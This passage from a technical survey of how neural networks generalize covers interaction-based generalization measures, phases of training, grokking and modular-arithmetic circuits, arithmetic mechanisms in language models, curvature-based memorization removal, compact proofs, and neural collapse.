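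Zhang, Ren and Lou applied this score to VGG-16 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They split the original training set in half and used one half as the "test set". They then trained a network on each half and counted the interactions the two networks shared. More than 70% of the first-order effect was generalizable, but only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect was. Across all orders, the generalizable share was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones.

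By this measure, most of the interaction effect in a fully trained network doesn't carry over to another sample from the same source. The network can still classify new images if the effects that don't carry over largely cancel one another. "Generalizable" here means only that an interaction carries over to another sample from the same source. If cows stand on grass in both halves of the data, both networks will probably learn an interaction between cow and grass, and it will count as generalizable even though it fails for cows on a beach.

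The decline from 70% to 33% is partly due to the number of possible interactions at each order. Ten parts form ten sets of order 1 but 210 sets of order 6. Suppose that 8 of the ten first-order interactions are salient in each network, but only 12 of the 210 sixth-order ones. If the second network's salient interactions and their signs were random, about 40% of the first network's first-order interactions would match by chance, but about 3% of its sixth-order ones. With these invented but plausible numbers, agreement at order 6 would be further above chance than agreement at order 1. High-order interactions may therefore generalize better than the raw percentages suggest.

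The threshold for salience may also make high-order interactions seem to generalize less well than they do. If the threshold is 0.10, an effect of 0.11 in one network and 0.09 in the other counts as a failure to generalize, although the networks nearly agree. Effects just above the threshold are the least stable, and noise in the network's scores disturbs high-order effects most, as Cheng and colleagues note. Chen and colleagues found with BERT that even two extractions from a single network can disagree. A useful control would train two networks on the same data from different starting weights. If they also agreed on only a third of the sixth-order effect, the change of data would not explain the low agreement.

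### Two phases of training

The order of a network's interactions changes in a regular way during training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported this for seven networks and six data sets in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then offered a mathematical explanation and further experiments in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. Their networks included AlexNet and VGG models for images, BERT for movie reviews and DGCNN for three-dimensional shapes.

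Before training, when the weights are random, medium-order interactions are the strongest. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrink toward zero while low-order ones grow. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of increasingly high order. The gap between test loss and training loss stays small during the first phase and starts to widen soon after the second begins. Zhang, Ren and Lou found the same two phases in VGG-16. After 8 of 256 training epochs, most of the interaction effect was in orders 1 and 2.

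Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, because the network learns generalizable and non-generalizable patterns at the same time. They also argue that different training examples begin to overfit at different times, which a single gap for the whole network can't show.

One network, BERT-Medium, didn't fit the pattern in the first phase, though its second phase looked normal. It began the first phase with mainly very low-order interactions. Cheng and colleagues started from a pretrained model, and they suggest that it had already learned these interactions from a large body of text.

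High-order interactions may appear to shrink in the first phase partly because the network's scores grow. Ren, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for salience at 3% of the average difference between a network's scores for visible and fully masked inputs, and divide the strengths by a total to make epochs comparable. If this average difference grows from 0.5 to 5 as the network becomes more confident, the threshold rises from 0.015 to 0.15, and a noisy effect of 0.05 stops being salient even though it hasn't changed. Some of the initial noise may therefore remain in the network but become small relative to its scores.

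The second phase is also linked to the widening gap only by timing. Many other things change during training, including the size of the weights and the confidence of the answers, so this link doesn't show that high-order interactions cause overfitting.

### Decay-shaped and spindle-shaped distributions

Cheng and colleagues describe a trained network's interactions as a mixture of two distributions. They propose that the distribution of generalizable interactions is decay-shaped, with most of the strength at low orders and very little at high ones, while that of non-generalizable interactions is spindle-shaped, with most of the strength at middle orders and little at either end.

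The spindle comes from the number of possible sets at each order. With n parts, there are n! / (m!(n − m)!) sets of order m. If noise gives every interaction an effect of about the same size, the total strength at each order is proportional to this number. For n = 10, the number of sets is largest at order 5, with 252, compared with 10 at order 1 and 1 at order 10.

For the decay shape, Cheng's team use the theory of Ren, Zhang and colleagues, in which random disturbances during training suppress high-order interactions. The theory treats training as a regression that finds the best effect for each interaction while noise disturbs the signal that switches the interaction on or off. The noise has a variance of 2^m σ², so it doubles with each added part. If we ignore the links between interactions, an AND interaction of order m keeps a fraction

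1 / (1 + 4^m σ²)

of the effect it would have without noise. The 4^m combines two factors of 2^m. One comes from the growing noise. The other arises because only one in 2^m masked inputs leaves all m parts visible, so the network has fewer chances to benefit from a high-order interaction.

| Order | Possible sets of ten parts | Effect kept when σ² = 0.01 | Effect kept when σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
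| 1 | 10 | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 45 | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 120 | 61% | 99% |
| 4 | 210 | 28% | 98% |
| 5 | 252 | 9% | 91% |
| 6 | 210 | 2% | 71% |
| 7 | 120 | under 1% | 38% |
| 8 | 45 | under 1% | 13% |
| 9 | 10 | under 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 1 | under 1% | under 1% |

With the larger amount of noise, little remains above order 4, as at the end of the first phase. As the noise falls, higher orders return one after another, as in the second phase. Cheng and colleagues report that the full formula closely matched the distributions they measured in real networks during overfitting. But the calculation works backwards from the interactions of the final, overfitted network. It can explain why simple interactions appear before complex ones, but not why the network ends up with those particular interactions.

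The peak at order 5 relies on assuming that noise affects every interaction equally. If each masked input's score contained independent noise instead, the noise in an AND effect would grow as 2^(m/2), and the total would peak at order 6. Cheng's team allow for some variation by fitting the number of parts that really interact, and eight such parts would put the peak at order 4. A peak in the middle is therefore a fairly robust sign of noise, but its exact position is not very informative.

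To test the idea, they trained several image networks and BERT-Medium until the networks overfitted. To make the overfitting clearer, they gave random labels to 1% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and 5% in a collection of bird photographs. They measured how the strength of the interactions at each order changed after the loss gap began to widen, and the changes had a spindle shape. They also added random noise to the weights of well-trained networks or adversarial perturbations to the images. The new interactions again had a spindle shape, and they grew stronger with more noise.

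The second experiment confirms that noise produces a spindle-shaped pattern. The claim that overfitting is a kind of noise goes further, since an interaction that helps a network memorize one picture isn't random for that picture. Cheng's team reply that the network learns such interactions to fit a few difficult examples, and that they act like noise on all the others. This is plausible and consistent with the spindle-shaped changes during overfitting.

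They then separated the two distributions in trained networks by fitting two numbers for each shape so that the sum of the shapes matched the measured strengths. When they added noise to a network, the spindle part grew and the decay part hardly changed. This method doesn't need a baseline network, so it might pass the prediction test that the agreement score fails. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the size of the spindle part ranks networks by their generalization gap.

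The separation uses only the total strength at each order and never checks a particular interaction on unseen data. Cheng and colleagues concede that their result describes a general trend, not whether any single interaction generalizes. An interaction in the decay part may fail to generalize, and one in the spindle part may succeed. Both cases appear in the later figures for VGG-16, where up to 30% of the first-order effect didn't generalize and about a third of the sixth-order effect did.

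### Three phases and the removal test

He and colleagues used the baseline network to track generalization directly and divided training into three phases. Their networks included ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and VGG-19 on Tiny-ImageNet, and two BERT models on text.

In the first phase, the network loses most of its initial noise and learns a few simple interactions, many of which the baseline network shares. Average generalization power rises. In the second phase, the network learns both low-order and higher-order interactions, and the new ones generalize less and less. The test loss still falls, but more slowly than the training loss. In the third phase, the network adds only high-order interactions, which often fail to generalize. The training loss keeps falling while the test loss stays level or rises.

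This account splits the earlier "second phase" at the point where further training stops helping, which is useful because complex interactions appear both before and after that point. He et al. acknowledge that nobody has proved why the three phases occur, and that the weaker generalization of high-order interactions is so far only an empirical finding.

They also tested whether non-generalizable interactions account for the generalization gap. Since the network's score is a sum of interactions, they could subtract the non-generalizable ones and recalculate the loss. Suppose a training picture has a score of 4, of which 1.5 comes from non-generalizable interactions, and a test picture has a score of 1.5, with non-generalizable effects that cancel out. The losses are 0.018 and 0.201, a gap of 0.183. After the subtraction, the training score is 2.5 and its loss is 0.079, while the test loss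 stays the same, so the gap falls to about 0.12.

The real networks behaved the same way. He and colleagues tested four image networks on Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 on bird photographs, and several language models on movie reviews. Removing the non-generalizable interactions clearly narrowed the gap between training and test loss, mainly by raising the training loss, and had little effect on the test loss. They conclude that these interactions are the direct cause of the gap.

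The result shows where a network's extra confidence about its training examples comes from, but the method of selecting interactions itself makes a narrower gap likely. The baseline network never trained on the original network's training pictures, so interactions found only in the original network are the most likely to result from having seen those pictures, and subtracting them should raise the training loss. The baseline network has already learned the correct answers for the test pictures, so the selection tends to keep the interactions that support those answers. Removing the same amount of effect at random would show how much the selection contributes to the narrower gap.

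The test also changes a sum calculated from the network's output, not the network itself. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if training prevented these interactions from forming, as researchers attempt when they train networks to favor interactions of one order. The paper is also an unfinished draft. It lists language models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights among those tested, but says elsewhere that the team had not evaluated any model with more than 1 billion.

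### Interactions that language models share

Language models from different companies have different designs and training data, so an interaction that several of them use is less likely to be an accident of one model's training. Zhang, Ren and Lou compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. In both pairs, the models shared the largest proportion of their effects at orders 1 and 2. Interactions of orders 8 to 10 were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

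In 2026, Lou and colleagues compared a wider range of models in pairs, including models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. They took 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, chose ten meaningful words in each prompt, and had both models in a pair score the same next word. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

Each prediction had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions were stronger on average, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. The unshared ones often canceled one another because some raised the score and others lowered it by similar amounts.

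To compare models, Lou's team calculated the share of the prediction that comes from shared interactions,

|v_shared| / (|v_shared| + |v_non|),

where v_shared is the sum of the shared effects and v_non the sum of the rest. Among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and LLaMA3-8B, this share was between 60.99% and 77.46%, even for models from different families. It was lower for older or weaker models such as BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B.

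These percentages describe the net effect after cancellation. Suppose a model's shared interactions add 3 to the score, while its other interactions add 5 and subtract 4. The shared interactions then make up 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of the net effect, but only 3 / (3 + 5 + 4), or 25%, of the total strength. The net figure is more informative if the canceling effects are noise, as Lou and colleagues believe. But if they represent real evidence for and against a word, the net figure makes the models look more alike than they are.

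The trend toward more sharing in stronger models is suggestive, but other differences could explain it. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most of the stronger models learned to predict the next word from the text before it. Newer models may also have more training text in common. Lou's team also chose a next word that both models ranked highly, which favors prompts where they already agree. A fairer test would compare weak and strong models of the same type, trained on the same text. The largest models in the study had about 14 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in the much larger models companies now use.

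## Explanations from circuits inside the network

Two networks with the same outputs have the same interactions, even if they compute those outputs in different ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse engineer trained networks to find circuits, and they explain generalization by the algorithm that a circuit carries out. For example, a network that has only stored a table of sums can't answer a sum missing from the table, but a network that uses a correct method of addition can. This view is easiest to test on tasks with an exact rule, so much of the evidence comes from arithmetic.

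### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of operations. One of these was division modulo 97, in which every result wraps around to a number from 0 to 96. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Training used half the table, and testing used the other half.

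Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly 100% at around a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed rise grokking. As with random labels, capacity can't explain the difference, because the number of weights never changed.

The delay grew quickly as data became scarcer. In a task about combining permutations, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, shrinking it by another 1% of the table lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

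### How a network adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and outputs the answer whose angle matches the total.

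An ordinary clock face, which adds modulo 12, shows how this works. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. To add 9 and 5:

1. The first layer represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. These are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. The middle layers combine them using the addition formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The cosine of the total is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.
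3. The output layer gives each possible answer, with angle z, the score cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 3 o'clock and −1 for 8 o'clock, so the network answers 2.

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbors are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the answer next to the correct one scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. The network separates the answers more clearly by using several circles at once. In the main network the key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so adding 1 to a number moves it by 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, 35/113 on the second, and so on. An answer that is 8 too high lands right beside the correct one on the first circle, because 8 × 14 = 112, one short of a full 113, but it lands almost opposite on the second. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and the one that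 is 8 too high gets only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by ablation, removing parts of the network to see what depends on them. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output scores clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also found that the last hidden layer passes its results to the output through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Without those directions the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

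The addition formulas hold for every pair of angles, so the network gets the unseen 70% of the table right for the same reason as the 30% it trained on. None of the explanations in the earlier sections accounts for individual test answers so directly. But the second step involves multiplying numbers, and Nanda and colleagues didn't work out how the hidden units do this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained that step in a related network and supported the explanation with a formal proof.

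Researchers have since found versions of the same algorithm elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model groks addition on images of numbers and uses the same formulas. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks use logarithms to reduce modular multiplication to addition. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier analyses had looked for frequencies suited to addition, and in those coordinates multiplication seemed to use all frequencies and have no simple description. Different training settings can also produce different circuits for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

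### Progress measures

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could follow it through training with two progress measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the circuit for addition improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, and it stays low as long as the network can answer the training examples from memory.

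| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In grokking, the network builds the circuit gradually, over thousands of epochs in which neither training loss nor test loss changes. Test loss drops suddenly at the end, when weight decay removes the memorized answers, which until then interfere with the circuit's answers on new pairs.

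The measures explain the jump only after training, because computing them requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. The researchers had no general way to predict when the jump would come, and analyzing one tiny network took a lot of manual effort.

### Why the generalizing circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network that already fits its training data should change its method. They trained with a total loss of

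classification loss + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the classification loss by making its scores larger and so more confident, but this usually takes larger weights. An efficient circuit is one that produces large scores from small weights. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Grokking happens when the network also learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

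A simulation tested this reasoning with two lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other correct only on the training inputs. When the generalizing table was more efficient but was learned more slowly, test loss fell after a delay. Test loss never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables were learned at the same speed.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a circuit for addition already gets it right. Suppose that, for equally confident answers, the weight penalty is 50 for the generalizing circuit and 0.1 per training example for the memorizing one. With 200 examples, the memorizing circuit has the lower penalty, at 20. With 1,000 examples, its penalty rises to 100, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues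 call the break-even point, here 500 examples, the critical dataset size. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so it shouldn't change this point.

They derived four predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Networks that memorized random labels needed larger weights to reach the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that used the circuit for addition did not.
- **Ungrokking.** They took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero.
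- **Weight decay.** The size at which this happened was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture. At least 6 of 200 training runs ended this way, and one of them reached a test accuracy of 83%.

Ungrokking is the most impressive result. The networks went back to memorizing even though they were given no new examples or wrong labels and already had an algorithm that fitted the smaller dataset perfectly. Few other explanations of generalization have predicted a previously unreported failure. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't strictly imply semi-grokking, since training could instead have settled on one circuit or the other.

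The account also fits the experiment with random labels, where no generalizing circuit exists and the network can only memorize. It makes Wilson's soft preference for simple solutions more concrete, because here the preference comes from a known penalty acting on known circuits.

The main weakness of the circuit-efficiency explanation is that grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division example. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker preference for efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay.

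Some papers explain the delay without circuits. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes it to the size of the weights, which can be large enough to fit the training data but too large to generalize. The paper uses this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking even in linear regression and Gaussian processes. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network contains a circuit. The evidence for a circuit in modular addition comes from the weights and ablations.

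### Grokking in the pretraining of a language model

These experiments repeated a small dataset thousands of times, whereas a language model usually sees each training text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in one such model, OLMoE, which is open and has 7 billion weights. They compared the loss on training texts with scores on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, using ten versions of the model saved during training.

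A text counted as memorized once its loss had become low and stayed there. The model memorized different groups of texts at different times, and its accuracy on related test questions rose later. This delay tended to be longer for groups it memorized later. The pattern is called local grokking because there was no single jump for the whole model.

Part of this pattern follows from how Li and colleagues grouped the test questions. They mainly used questions that the model eventually answered correctly every time, and grouped them by when this began, so accuracy in each group had to rise around that time. Low loss is also weaker evidence of memorization here than in arithmetic. They note that loss can be low on texts the model hasn't yet seen, because the model can piece them together from what it has already learned.

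Changes inside the model OLMoE tracked its test accuracy more closely than training loss did. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (experts) and sends each token to a few of them. After the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, related texts began to take more similar paths through the experts, and each text's path became smoother from layer to layer. Across the four subjects, the difference between paths had correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 with test accuracy, and smoothness had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The correlations for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, but they would have been strongly negative if accuracy had risen as loss fell.

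This fits the idea that the model comes to process similar texts in a shared way instead of separately. But the correlations cover at most ten versions of one model, all from after its accuracy began to rise steadily. Any quantity that changed steadily over the same period would also have correlated strongly. The paths also show only which experts the model uses, not what those experts compute.

### Arithmetic in language models

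Two groups have tried to identify the computation language models use to do ordinary arithmetic, and they reached different conclusions about some of the same models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. To find which components mattered, they gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activations with those from a different problem, and checked whether the answer changed. The circuit they found in Llama3-8B accounted for 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

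Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such a rule a heuristic, and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one. No single heuristic gives the answer, but several together can. For example, if one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of stored answers.

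Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a mechanism much closer to the grokked network's. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, a shape Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix. To compute 47 + 38, a model can add 7 and 8 on the circle of 10 to get the final digit, 5, while the circle of 100 gives 85. In GPT-J, attention layers bring together the helices for the two numbers, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers read off the answer.

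To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted the representation of the right one. Inserting all of a layer's activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting a fitted helix, which has only nine coordinates, raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. But on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions in which the activations varied most, so the models probably use other structure for those tasks.

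The two accounts may describe one mechanism at different levels. A unit that responds to part of the circle of ten would look like a heuristic for numbers with certain final digits, and a unit that responds to part of the circle of 100 would look like a heuristic for a range. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the circles found in earlier work are only part of a more complex mechanism. GPT-J got 80.5% of these small sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%, which suggests that these models don't carry out addition exactly. The network that grokked modular addition was right almost every time.

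Neither study directly tests whether the mechanism generalizes. Both use numbers short enough to fit in a single token, and web text probably includes most sums of two numbers below 100. A better test would use problems that the training text is unlikely to contain.

### Separating memorizing weights from generalizing ones

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorization from whole models without first identifying any algorithm. They used the curvature of the loss, which is high in the directions that make a minimum sharp.

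A memorized example usually has high curvature, because small changes to the weights destroy the exact match. But each memorized example depends on its own directions in weight space. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized example and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 1 in the first direction and only 0.1 in the second. Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the directions with the lowest average curvature.

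They first tried this on a network trained on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, still below the 77.2% of a network trained without random labels. Unlike He and colleagues' removal of non-generalizable interactions, this edit changed the network itself, so it provides better evidence that memorized content can be separate from what the network uses on new images, and can even lower its accuracy on them.

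In a language model with 7 billion weights, the edit cut word-for-word recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, the rate fell to 16.1%, compared with 60.0% under a competing method that learns from examples of what to forget. The edited model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
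| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit hurt the model's performance on mathematics nearly as much as one would expect if the model had partly memorized it. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic facts, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, low average curvature identifies specialized weights, whether or not they generalize. Such an edit could then damage the circuit for modular addition in a model that rarely adds, even though that circuit implements a general algorithm.

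### Compact proofs

If researchers understand a network's algorithm, they should be able to use it to prove that the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

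Trying all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves a network's accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A compact proof uses the mechanism to check fewer cases. For instance, the networks combine their inputs so that if one gives the right answer for 7, 7, 50, 30, for 20, 20, 50, 30, and for similar simplified lists, it must also give the right answer for 7, 20, 50, 30. The proof then needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. Where the explanation doesn't cover what the network does, the proof uses the worst case.

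| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations | Increase in work if the range of numbers doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 32 times |
| Check simplified lists | 95.3% | 34 million | 8 times |
| Use the whole mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million | 4 times |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five points of accuracy. The third saves much less additional work and loses another 25 points, because the networks only approximately follow the mechanism. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues got tighter guarantees for networks that followed the mechanism more closely. A proof can therefore be used to evaluate an explanation, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of a network.

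A compact proof covers every possible input and holds with certainty, unlike the statistical bounds on whole networks. But it requires an exact description of the possible inputs and their correct answers. Such a description is easy to write for lists of four numbers, but nobody has one for photographs of cows.

Errors in an explanation can also grow with the network's depth, since each layer can magnify errors from the layers before it. If an explanation is off by 0.01 at each layer, and a layer can magnify earlier errors by up to a factor of 3, the error could reach about 295 after ten layers. Real errors mostly don't build up like this, but a proof has to allow for it unless someone can explain why they don't. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer network, where simplifying four matrices separately made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation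 exists.

Another obstacle is that people had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build one from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activations at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The error at each layer is at most the previous layer's error times the most the layer can magnify it, plus a new error that arises partly because features interact. In a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each hidden unit made up only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to keep features apart raised this to 80% but made its descriptions of the activations about 20% less accurate. The method gives useful bounds for single layers, but its bounds for a whole model are still vacuous. The proofs it outlines also concern the loss on the training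 data, so even a tight one would need a further argument to cover new text.

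## Whether geometry explains generalization or only accompanies it

Researchers can compute geometric measures for almost any network, whereas they have worked out complete circuits mainly for small networks and narrow tasks. Many geometric measures correlate with accuracy. But well-organized features may be a side effect of learning the right pattern, in which case the geometry would not explain why the network generalizes. Critics have raised four objections along these lines, and each has at least a partial reply.

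### Neural collapse on training and test images

Neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to a point late in training, was first found in training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran checked whether test images collapse too. They trained three networks on each of five image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, for 80,000 steps, by which time the networks made no training errors and had a loss close to zero. They measured collapse by the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them.

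On training images, the ratio usually fell close to zero, with some exceptions on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. On test images, it did not become negligible in any of the 15 combinations. Hui's team also tried a weaker definition, in which a test image may land on any class's point, including a wrong one. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 didn't meet that definition either.

Training collapse and test collapse can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test clouds became tighter and the training clouds looser. The networks with the most data generalized best but had collapsed least on their training images. Hui's team note that this difference might vanish with unlimited training, because every training cloud should eventually shrink to a point. But then training collapse would be the same for every training set size,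 so it couldn't explain why more data helps.

The test clouds did become tighter as accuracy improved, so a defender of the geometric view could reply that only they matter. But Hui's team find this tightening unsurprising, since widely scattered test features would lead to errors. This is a real difficulty for the geometric view, because collapse on training images doesn't distinguish better networks from worse ones, and collapse on test images is close to being another measure of test error.

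We can also change the geometry without changing any answers. Suppose we add layers to a trained network that turn its answer into a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The new last-layer features are perfectly collapsed, even on test images, but the network makes the same mistakes as before. Collapse therefore fails the part of the intervention test that requires a cause to stay roughly the same when the errors do. Collapse also isn't necessary for good generalization. A network that sees each example at most once never fits its training data closely enough to collapse, and Nakkiran and others found in earlier experiments that such networks can generalize as well as networks that do collapse.

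Collapse may do harm when a network later has to learn a finer distinction. If a network learns only to tell animals from objects, and its features collapse completely to two points, a classifier using those features can't tell a cat from a horse. With four classes in each group, it could get at most 25% right. Hui's team trained ResNet-18 on this two-way task with 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, saving versions along the way. They then retrained each version to recognize all eight classes, using another 10,000 pictures. The more collapsed versions ended up less accurate, and a similar experiment with odd and even digits had the same result. However, the more collapsed versions had generally also trained longer on the two-way task, and long training may make weights harder to adapt for reasons unrelated to collapse.

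### Collapse with random labels

In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul cite a 2020 experiment by Dustin Mixon and others in which networks trained on random labels still collapsed in the last layer. Collapse there therefore can't show whether a network will generalize. Galanti's team accept this but argue that the earlier layers do contain that information.

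A network's effective depth is the first layer whose features put nearly all the training pictures closest to the mean of their own class. In a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, classifying pictures by the nearest class mean was over 98% accurate from layer 5 onward. When 10% or 25% of the labels were random, it reached that accuracy only at layer 6. On MNIST, where the required accuracy was 99%, making just 2% of the labels random raised the effective depth from 5 to 10. The last layer separated the training classes in all these networks, so measuring only that layer would have missed the differences.

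Galanti and colleagues also use effective depth to bound the test error. Suppose a network trained on one half of the data gets 5% of the other half wrong. If we replace the labels it got wrong with the network's answers, the network fits both halves perfectly, so its depth is enough to fit data with that many wrong labels. If fitting the data with 10% of the second half's labels wrong would take more depth than the network uses, its error is therefore probably below 10%.

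| Data | Measured test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) | 10% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26–27% | 53–66%, depending on the number of layers |

These bounds are loose but informative. Five older bounds based on the size of the weights exceeded 3,900 for the same networks and were therefore vacuous. But the argument for the newer bounds assumes that a network's mistakes are spread evenly, like random labels, whereas real networks confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail.

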